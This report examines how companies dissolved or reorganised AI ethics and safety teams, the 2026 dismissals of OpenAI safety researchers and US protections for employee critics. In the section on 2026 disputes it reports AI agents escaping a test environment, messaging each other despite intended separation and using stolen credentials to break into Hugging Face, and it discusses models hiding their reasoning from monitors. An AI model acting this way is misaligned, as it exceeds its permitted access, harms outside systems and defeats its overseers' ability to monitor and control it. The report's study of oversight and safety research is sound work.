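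Global affairs also handles lobbying. A researcher there who finds that a chatbot harms its users will report, a few levels up, to an executive who is trying to persuade governments not to regulate chatbots too strictly. Anthropic, by contrast, had put its societal research and its policy work in separate departments that March.

The company's broader strategy probably influenced the timing more than the team's findings did. Google was absorbing DeepMind into the rest of the business. That August, Nolan (2026) had described the laboratory's troubles in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

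### Four teams at OpenAI

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it made the unusually specific promise to give the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was to work out within those four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves.

The promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company's supply grew. If OpenAI had 100 units then and later tripled its supply to 300, the team would still be due only 20 units, less than 7 per cent of the new total. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received even the promised amount.

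Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and merged its work into other research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). The broken promise makes Leike's criticism more credible than a general complaint from a departing manager. It also shows how a company can weaken a team without changing the organisation chart, since researchers can't do much of this work without training models.

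Others left one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that roughly 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up".

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board on AGI and led its AGI Readiness team, also left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that OpenAI had increasingly restricted his published research. He put it more mildly in his own post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, writing that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications, that he could not publish on every subject he cared about. He thought it reasonable for companies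 to have some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

Brundage said he also left because he wanted to be, and to seem, less biased when he wrote about AI policy, and because he felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, which he said OpenAI's leaders would not find controversial. He still encouraged people to work there. His departure is therefore good evidence that a safety adviser can find publication review too restrictive even without a dispute over a particular paper.

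Brundage's teams had started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and led work on the company's first few system cards. When he left, OpenAI moved the economic research group, which had recently been part of AGI Readiness, under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. It spread the remaining staff among other teams and began transferring some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. She told colleagues that, with Brundage and the team gone, she could pursue the company's mission more effectively from outside.

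Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI disbanded this team too in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Any project that had come from Brundage's team had then seen its team disbanded twice in less than 18 months.

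This closure was probably less alarming than the team's name made it sound. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described Mission Alignment as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and AI's effects. The company called the change routine and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, but did not say where. Closing such a team is much weaker evidence about safety than dissolving Superalignment, which did technical research on controlling AI.

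Accounts conflict on whether the latest team, OpenAI's Preparedness team, has closed. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. A spokesperson then told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The article had first appeared without a comment from OpenAI, which its correction calls a mistake.

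Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin objected that "no single team now holds the whole picture". For example, a model might be only moderately good at hacking and at AI research but dangerous because it could combine the two. Jain could presumably notice that if the three groups share their results and she has time to put them together.

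### How the cases turned out

The table groups these cases, and a few earlier ones, by what happened to the team. Some teams appear twice because their companies changed them in stages. The table excludes the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI because the company accused three individuals of misconduct and did not reorganise a team.

| Outcome | Team and date | Known size | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
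|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved | Twitter's ethics team, November 2022 | Not known | Mass layoffs | Nowhere obvious |
| Dissolved | Microsoft Ethics and Society, March 2023 | About 7 | Many others are now accountable for the work | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| Dissolved | OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | Not known | The work belongs in wider research | Other research teams |
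| Dissolved | OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Not known | None known, but its leader was leaving | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| Dissolved | OpenAI Mission Alignment, early 2026 | 7 | Routine reorganisation | Unspecified similar roles |
| Moved into product teams | Most of Microsoft Ethics and Society, October 2022 | About 30 at its peak | Pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly | Product teams and other departments |
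| Moved into product teams | Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | Not known | More focus on generative AI | Generative AI and infrastructure |
| Moved beside the model builders | Google's responsible-AI researchers, April 2024 | Not known | To be closer to the models | DeepMind |
| Merged under a new executive | Google's responsible-AI teams, February 2021 | About 100 that May | To centralise the work | Croak's organisation |
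| Merged under a new executive | Google Responsible Innovation, early 2024 | Not known | Clearer responsibility | Mostly trust and safety |
| Merged under a new executive | Google AI responsibility, September 2026 | About 90 | To bring similar teams together | Global affairs |
| Narrowed in scope | Facebook Responsible AI, reported in 2021 | Not known | Not known | Misinformation stayed with other departments |
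| Kept | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Not known | It governs the whole company | Unchanged |
| Kept | Salesforce's ethics office, moved in 2021 | Not known | Not known | The same office, inside the product organisation |
| Disputed | OpenAI Preparedness, July 2026 | Not known | The team still exists | Three leaders under the head of safety |

In most of these cases the company kept at least some of the staff. "Disbanded" usually meant that the company had cut the manager's post and the shared budget, and that the staff no longer had a reason to meet as a group.

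### Does dispersal put specialists closer to decisions?

Companies often defend these changes by saying that specialists achieve more when they work beside the people who make the product. Montgomery said this about Microsoft's product teams, and Pichai said something similar about DeepMind. The argument is a good one, since embedded specialists see problems while they are still easy to fix. The Image Creator memo may support it, because a well-informed central team proposed two remedies and, by its members' account, got neither. Someone on the product team might have built the block on artists' names without asking anybody.

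The argument is also convenient for a manager who wants fewer objections. Montgomery told his staff that he was moving people because of pressure to release products quickly, and described the benefits of spreading them out only later in the meeting. A change made for speed can still improve safety, but his explanation suggests that evidence of better results was not Microsoft's reason for making it. The central group was supposed to remain, but it ended five months later.

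A company could test the claim with records it already has. It would need to compare the same kinds of products before and after the specialists moved. Ideally, it would move some specialists later than others, to separate the effects of the move from everything else that changed that year.

- The number of weeks before launch at which a specialist first saw each product.
- The number of products that the company changed, delayed or cancelled because of a specialist's advice.
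- The share of their time that the transferred specialists still spent on reducing harm a year later.
- The number of serious faults that users found after release, including faults that involved more than one product.

Any one of these measurements could easily mislead on its own. Suppose a central team of ten reviews 40 products a year and gets 12 changed, a success rate of 30 per cent. The company then assigns one specialist to each of ten product teams, and they get 8 of those 10 products changed. Fewer products are changed, and 30 no longer have a specialist, but managers can truthfully say that the specialists have more influence because their success rate has risen to 80 per cent. Whether users are safer depends on which products lost their reviewer and how important the changes were.

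No company in the table has published a comparison like this. Microsoft reports how many reviews its staff carry out, but these totals don't show what happened to the work of the designers who moved. Google (2026) describes "expert reviews" of its AI launches, which helps explain the procedure, but the description would be far more informative with the number of launches the experts stopped.

The interview studies offer some indirect evidence for and against putting an ethics specialist on every team. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought product teams usually chose quick patches when left to themselves, which is a reason to do it. But ethics workers lose their contacts when companies reorganise, so moving them onto teams can take away the influence it is meant to give them.

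Microsoft probably has the strongest defence of any company here. It kept a central office to set the rules and said it had more people in product teams to apply them, which is close to the mixed arrangement that most of MIT Sloan Management Review's experts described. The weakness, which former members of Ethics and Society pointed out, is that somebody has to turn a general rule into a decision about a particular product, and a product team doing this alone and under pressure may choose the easiest interpretation.

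Spreading ethics specialists across product teams harms public criticism more than everyday fixes. A specialist on the Image Creator team can propose a filter, but is unlikely to get six months to study how all of Microsoft's products affect artists, or a manager who would defend the resulting paper. Brundage's teams had published on regulation and on the effects of language models on society, questions no product manager needs answered. A company's products can therefore improve while nobody there has the job of telling the public what is wrong with them.

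### Why a list of closures can mislead

The table can't show what proportion of ethics teams close in a given year, or whether that proportion is rising. It covers only six companies, all well-known American technology firms that journalists watch closely, while roughly 920 companies in the survey by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO said they had a team or other resource for AI governance. News organisations also report closures much more often than they report teams surviving or growing.

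General layoffs and reorganisations affect other teams as well as ethics teams. About seven of the 10,000 people Microsoft laid off in early 2023 worked in Ethics and Society. Meta reorganised its ordinary AI teams in 2023 and again in May 2025, when it split one large organisation into smaller ones to develop products faster, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). No executives left and nobody lost their job in the 2025 change.

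Nobody seems to have compared ethics teams with teams of similar size and age that also bring in little revenue, such as basic research or accessibility. Without that comparison, we can't show that companies treat ethics teams worse than others. The timing suggests worse treatment in a few cases, because Microsoft and Meta both broke up their ethics teams as they hurried to release generative AI. But that hurry also gave them a reason to move engineers of every kind.

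The size of an ethics team is a poor guide to its influence. Google promised to have 200 ethics researchers, but a company can employ that many and ignore their advice. Microsoft's claim to have increased the number of accountable people is even harder to interpret, because that number might include a product manager who spends an hour a month on a checklist. A small group can also have influence, as when nine people at Anthropic built Clio, a tool that became part of the company's safety monitoring.

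A team's computing budget, the launches it delayed and the papers it published are better measures, but companies rarely disclose them. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is valuable because the company named a figure, so people could later say that it had not delivered. Nobody can check a vaguer promise, such as one to "continue to prioritise" responsible AI.

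## What do the 2026 disputes over safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic show?

The best-known disputes of 2026 involved individual researchers rather than whole teams. They followed a hack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within three months, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that reached over 100 million people, and OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the hack.

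### OpenAI brings in METR

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to examine what OpenAI's agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. They had questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, and the company invited them back twice, first to answer those questions and then to provide fuller records. They spent six days there in total.

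METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period METR could investigate and excluded earlier incidents and OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the general terms of the work and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

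In the report, published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had found a way to message one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR admitted in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

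### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

Employees of several AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. According to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers believed that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act.

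By that evening the signers included 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Mowshowitz quoted a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that put these at 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent of each workforce. The three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed gave a final figure of 394 OpenAI signers. Many employees of these companies don't do research, so the share of researchers who signed was presumably higher.

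OpenAI publicly supported the petition. Signers from the company included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed, Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman did not sign, according to The Standard (2026), but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. He also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios (2026) reported.

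There is no public sign that OpenAI punished anyone for signing. But the petition was easy for a company to tolerate, because it asked the government to act and accused no employer of misconduct. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that it was "softpedaling". Altman's remark also makes it hard to tell how much employees were pressuring their managers and how much they were working with them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which many people wanted the option of slowing down but no company could risk doing so alone. Such a company might welcome a petition from its own staff.

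### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on the social network X on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

Coxon worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and not on a safety team. Some coverage implied that he had spent three years at Anthropic, but he said the three years covered his research at both companies. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares when he left.

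His job and his short stay matter more for some of his claims than for others. He claimed, for example, that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Anyone can learn that by talking to colleagues, who can also confirm it. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, also still an employee, wrote that it could happen in the next few years.

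Coxon's other claim, that the companies were putting the race ahead of safety, is harder for someone who worked in pre-training to support. He would have known how hard his own team was pushing, but not necessarily what the safety teams had found or which of their requests executives had refused. Hubinger's and Marks's quoted replies were about the danger of the technology, so they don't confirm this claim. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and giving up his shares makes it easier to believe that he meant what he wrote, but he could have meant it and still been wrong.

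Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press's request for comment. The company had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. A few weeks later, The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) linked to a report that Anthropic had warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" in the documents for its planned share sale. Companies list every serious risk they can in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon's fears as absurd while giving investors a similar warning.

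### What politicians did about it

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of Coxon's posts. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, but it had not become law by early December.

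Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrower bill about data centres. Some Democrats were also unconvinced. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would spare other committees' staff from learning the subject.

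New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come after Menin's office warned that it could issue subpoenas. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who leads the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The council was considering bills that would require outside checks on some AI systems and give whistleblowers a share of the fines companies paid.

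Coxon's posts probably caused much of this activity, since politicians were answering him by name. But they had also spent the summer reading about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. His warning might have got much less attention a year earlier.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

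On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a summary in The News International's *OpenAI takes action against three researchers over sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals to reporters that day, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

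The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which are responsible for safety at the company. The letter gives the fullest account of their jobs.

Korbak and Balesni worked on "chain-of-thought monitorability". Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, so people can read it and sometimes notice that a model is planning to cheat. This stops working if a model learns to hide its reasoning, or if engineers adopt a design in which the model reasons in a form people can't read. Before joining OpenAI, all three had helped start a paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry.

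- Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he investigated why the reasoning of its newest models had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.
- Balesni helped to found Apollo Research. He also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to promise that they would keep their models' reasoning readable.
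- Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She helped to run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and she coined the term "pacing" that the July petition adopted.

Each of them also described the dismissal on X. The table combines the letter with these posts, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

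| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents, and kept his managers informed |
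| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang gave the most detailed explanation. She said her own messages and the executive's appeared in one inbox, with nothing to show whose they were. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

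The three also denied things that OpenAI had not publicly accused them of. In September, *The Information* had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers said they were not the source and that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour about a memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

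### What OpenAI says, and what it has not disclosed

On 9 October OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

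OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account, in which METR was the only reason he was given. OpenAI may have had other reasons that it didn't tell him, or he may have described the meeting incompletely. METR could have said whether anything in its dealings with him looked improper, but it declined to comment.

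Several basic facts are still not public:

- What information each person is supposed to have mishandled, and who received it.
- Which written policies they broke, and when those policies came into force.
- Whether a manager had approved what Korbak and Balesni shared.
- Who carried out the investigation, and whether the three could answer its findings before OpenAI decided to dismiss them.

Records could probably settle much of this. OpenAI should have Wang's requests to the IT department and her message to the executive if her account is right, or evidence of more than one violation by each person if its own account is right. Neither side has published such records, possibly with good reason, since employers rarely release personnel files and former employees may have no right to take messages with them.

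A real violation and a dislike of the employees' work could both have played a part in the dismissals, as they could have when Google dismissed Mitchell over document handling. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", meaning the stated reasons were an excuse. The timing makes people suspicious, because two of the three employees had just investigated an embarrassing failure by their employer. But such an investigation also gives investigators unusual access to secrets, and so more chances to mishandle them.

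### Who decides what an evaluator may hear?

An employee who deals with an outside evaluator needs to know what the evaluator may see and what it may publish. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI and METR had agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information and that METR could tell readers if something important was missing. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also removed part of a name that one agent had given itself, citing intellectual property.

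METR's staff had already seen that name in the transcripts, so OpenAI was willing to let them know things it would not let them publish. An employee talking to them had to judge what he could tell them in the first place. Korbak presumably knew about earlier incidents and about OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack, neither of which METR was there to study. If an evaluator had asked him why the agents behaved as they did, and the honest answer depended on how OpenAI had trained them, he could have refused, asked a lawyer and answered the next day, or decided for himself. The first visit was planned to last only two days, so waiting a day for an answer would have set the evaluators back considerably.

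OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether rules for this existed. OpenAI's first statement referred to "established company procedures", and it later referred to "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company may have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information but no specific rule about what to tell an evaluator it has invited in. An employee might then reasonably think the invitation allowed the conversation, while a security officer thought the general rule still applied.

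OpenAI has published an explanation of the confidentiality and publication terms that govern its work with outside testers. Such terms are useful, but they mainly cover what testers must keep secret and don't necessarily specify what the company's employees should hand over to them.

Balesni's situation was less like a normal evaluation because he was discussing possible commitments between companies, so some of the people he needed to persuade may have worked for competitors. The letter gives two reasons to think he had permission: board members and senior executives knew about the project and supported it, and he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. But supporting a project doesn't mean approving every document, and the person who wants to share a document may not be the best judge of what is sensitive in it. OpenAI could fairly have asked for a second person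 to check the documents, but if it never did, dismissing him for not getting that check was harsh.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. Balesni's defence is much like his. The company therefore had more than two years to tell safety staff who must approve such a document. If it gave them that instruction, publishing it would strengthen the company's case considerably.

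### OpenAI's case for secrecy

A company that gives evaluators internal access has good reasons to control what they learn. A training method can be very valuable to a competitor, and an evaluator may work with several competitors at once. Even a careful evaluator who knows two companies' secrets could reveal one by accident, for instance by asking an unusually well-informed question. METR staff began using Anthropic's internal tools in October 2026, the same month that OpenAI defended the dismissals.

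Some secrets also protect the public. A full account of how the agents broke into Hugging Face might help a criminal do the same. And OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when companies have to be especially careful about who learns important information before investors do.

Safety staff themselves need the company to keep secrets well, because executives will tell them less about unreleased models if they expect the details to appear in the press. The article about Astra had come out only a month earlier. The researchers say they had nothing to do with it, but someone leaked the information, and a company in that position would naturally look closely at anyone who regularly talked to outsiders.

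Almost any employer would investigate an employee who had opened an executive's confidential emails, and it might be wrong to accept an innocent explanation without checking it. But if Wang's explanation held up, the main fault was in OpenAI's computer systems.

### The researchers' fear of silence

Korbak and colleagues argued that their dismissals would frighten the people who remained. They wrote that if behaviour that seemed normal in September led to dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". Wang went further on X, warning colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

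This can happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees can avoid the offence if they know what it was, but if they know only that it involved outsiders, they will probably avoid outsiders. They may wait for a lawyer before answering a simple question, or answer only what an evaluator asked without mentioning that the data is incomplete.

METR's investigation shows why that would matter. Its staff noticed problems with the first datasets, and OpenAI employees took the time to explain how they had been put together and to collect better ones. METR believed the broader data greatly improved its report. A nervous employee could have skipped this extra work without breaking any rules, leaving METR with the worse data.

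OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three by telling staff which kinds of information they may share with a contracted evaluator, who decides in doubtful cases, and how quickly that person must reply. Its general assurance that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns is less helpful, because the researchers complain that they can't tell which conduct counts as raising concerns and which as mishandling information.

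### What had happened by December

The letter's first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had made this promise on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break it. They also wanted OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

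OpenAI has partly kept the promise about auditors. On 22 October METR published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which Balesni co-founded. Outside evaluation at OpenAI continued after the dismissals, though with narrower access than Altman had promised.

Progress on the other recommendations is harder to judge. OpenAI said it agreed with them, but it does not appear to have published rules on what employees may tell evaluators. It may have given its staff such rules privately.

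Outsiders also know little about the reaction inside OpenAI. Forlini described a debate on social media and within the company, and the three researchers referred to rumours circulating among staff. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", but there seems to have been no public protest on the scale of the Google employees' petition for Gebru. OpenAI's staff may have been afraid to protest, as one would expect from the letter, or they may have known things that made the company's account more convincing. Outsiders can't tell which, because staff could have stayed quiet for either reason.

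No lawsuit over the dismissals appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of who was right, because such a case's outcome would depend on contracts and on which disclosures the law protects.

### Staying, signing, resigning and being dismissed

The table compares what people made public in each of these ways, what happened next, and why it is hard to be sure that the disclosure led to it.

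| Route | What became public | What followed | Doubts about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying and helping METR (OpenAI staff) | A detailed account of the hack, minus redactions | Altman promised evaluators wider access | Coxon's warning came between the report and the promise |
| Staying and speaking (Hubinger and Marks) | Their belief that AI could cause human extinction | Journalists and politicians took Coxon's warning as one shared by other insiders | His posts were already spreading widely |
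| Signing the petition (over 1,200 people) | A request to the US government, with no inside information | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Both companies may have held this view already |
| Resigning (Coxon) | A warning and an accusation, without documents | Calls for action in Congress, and an invitation to testify in New York | The summer's hacks had already alarmed politicians |
| Being dismissed (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) | A letter and three personal accounts | OpenAI repeated its promises and signed agreements with assessors | Altman had made the main promise before the dismissals |

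The people who stayed and did their jobs produced the evidence most useful to outsiders. METR's report contains numbers, dates and examples that an expert can dispute. It reached the public only because OpenAI invited METR in and employees answered its questions. Coxon provided no comparable evidence, but far more people heard him, and politicians responded to him within days.

Coxon's resignation probably worked so well partly because others stayed. Hubinger and Marks could confirm that the fear was common inside Anthropic, and they were harder to dismiss as disgruntled former employees. There is no public report that Anthropic punished either of them. That is a good sign about the company, though its leaders have made similar statements about the danger, and neither man accused the company of wrongdoing in his quoted remarks.

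The OpenAI dismissals differed from Gebru's dispute with Google because none of the three is known to have published criticism that OpenAI wanted to stop. By their own accounts, the disputes were about private conversations and a private inbox. Their public criticism came afterwards. As companies let more evaluators in, more safety staff will have conversations like Korbak's. Publication review, the procedure at the centre of the Google dispute, doesn't cover what an employee says in a meeting.

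Leaving also has a downside for the public. Coxon can no longer see how Anthropic trains its next model, and Korbak can no longer explain OpenAI's data to METR. If most people who are willing to criticise these companies resign or lose their jobs, evaluators will find fewer employees who want to help them.

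## What protects an employee who criticises the company in public?

American law gives little protection to an employee who publicly criticises an employer's product. Most employment in the United States is "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. The First Amendment rarely helps, because it restricts only the government. A researcher fired over a paper might have a constitutional claim against a state university, but not against Google. Connecticut is unusual in having a statute that extends this protection to employees of private companies, though it has an exception for speech that substantially interferes with someone's work.

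Employees therefore have to find a law that covers what they did. Judges in some states have created such protections. In California, dismissing someone for reporting a violation of the law would probably be wrongful even without a statute, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers. New York's courts have left the matter to the legislature, as the law firm Sanford Heisler explains. Neither approach protects an employee whose paper argues that a legal product does harm.

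### When labour law protects criticism

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. They can take complaints about pay, safety or discrimination at work to customers, journalists or politicians. The Act covers actions like the 2018 walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment.

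The Act largely excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on these matters carry weight. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. This leaves many of the people best placed to speak without the Act's protection, since the head of an ethics team usually has both inside knowledge and a public reputation. Gebru, who co-led her group at Google, would probably have counted as a supervisor, though a researcher with no staff usually would not.

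Even employees covered by the Act can lose its protection if they attack their employer's product. In 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case about technicians at the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company in Charlotte, North Carolina. Their contract had expired, and their union wanted to keep a rule that sent every dismissal to an independent arbitrator. They picketed peacefully in their free time for weeks, and nobody objected.

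Then some of the technicians printed 5,000 handbills and left them in barber shops, restaurants and buses. Under the headline "Is Charlotte a second-class city?", they complained that the station's television programmes were all on film. According to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, the handbill did not mention the union or the dispute. The new television service was losing about $10,000 a month. The company dismissed ten technicians, nine of whom had sponsored or distributed the handbill.

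The Court upheld the dismissal of the nine technicians. It held that there is "no more elemental cause for discharge of an employee than disloyalty", and that the handbill concerned finance and public relations, which were management's responsibility. The technicians' appeal to the public interest counted against them, because the Court treated the handbill as an attack "purporting to be made in the interest of the public" and separate from the labour dispute. Three justices dissented, pointing out that the statute didn't mention disloyalty and that many lawful union tactics would look disloyal between friends.

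Criticism that mentions a labour dispute isn't always protected either. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of sandwich-shop workers in Minneapolis whose posters called for paid sick leave and suggested that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The posters were plainly about working conditions, but the court thought the attack on the food was too disloyal to be protected.

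### The rule applied to a critical paper

Suppose the company with the biased hiring software releases it despite the gap in its results for qualified men and women. An ethics researcher publishes her test results without permission, and the company dismisses her. Her lawyer would work through roughly these steps.

1. Does her contract limit the reasons for dismissal? Probably not, so she is an at-will employee.
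2. Does the Act cover her? It does if she works alone or alongside equals. If she hires and directs two junior researchers, it probably doesn't.
3. Did she act with other employees, or on their behalf? Two colleagues as co-authors would help. A paper she wrote alone for academic readers is much weaker.
4. Is the paper about working conditions? It is about job applicants at other companies, so the answer is almost certainly no, and her claim probably fails here.
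5. If she had a dispute with her employer, could readers tell? A private hope that the paper would win her team more staff wouldn't be enough, because the technicians in Charlotte also had an undisclosed motive.
6. Was the attack disloyal, reckless or knowingly false? Careful results would help her, but confidential test data would give the company another reason to dismiss her.

She has one argument that the technicians lacked, which is that her company pays her to find faults. The Court objected that the technicians had attacked the interests they "were being paid to conserve and develop". The company would answer that it pays her to report faults to managers, and unless she has a written right to publish, it probably has the stronger argument.

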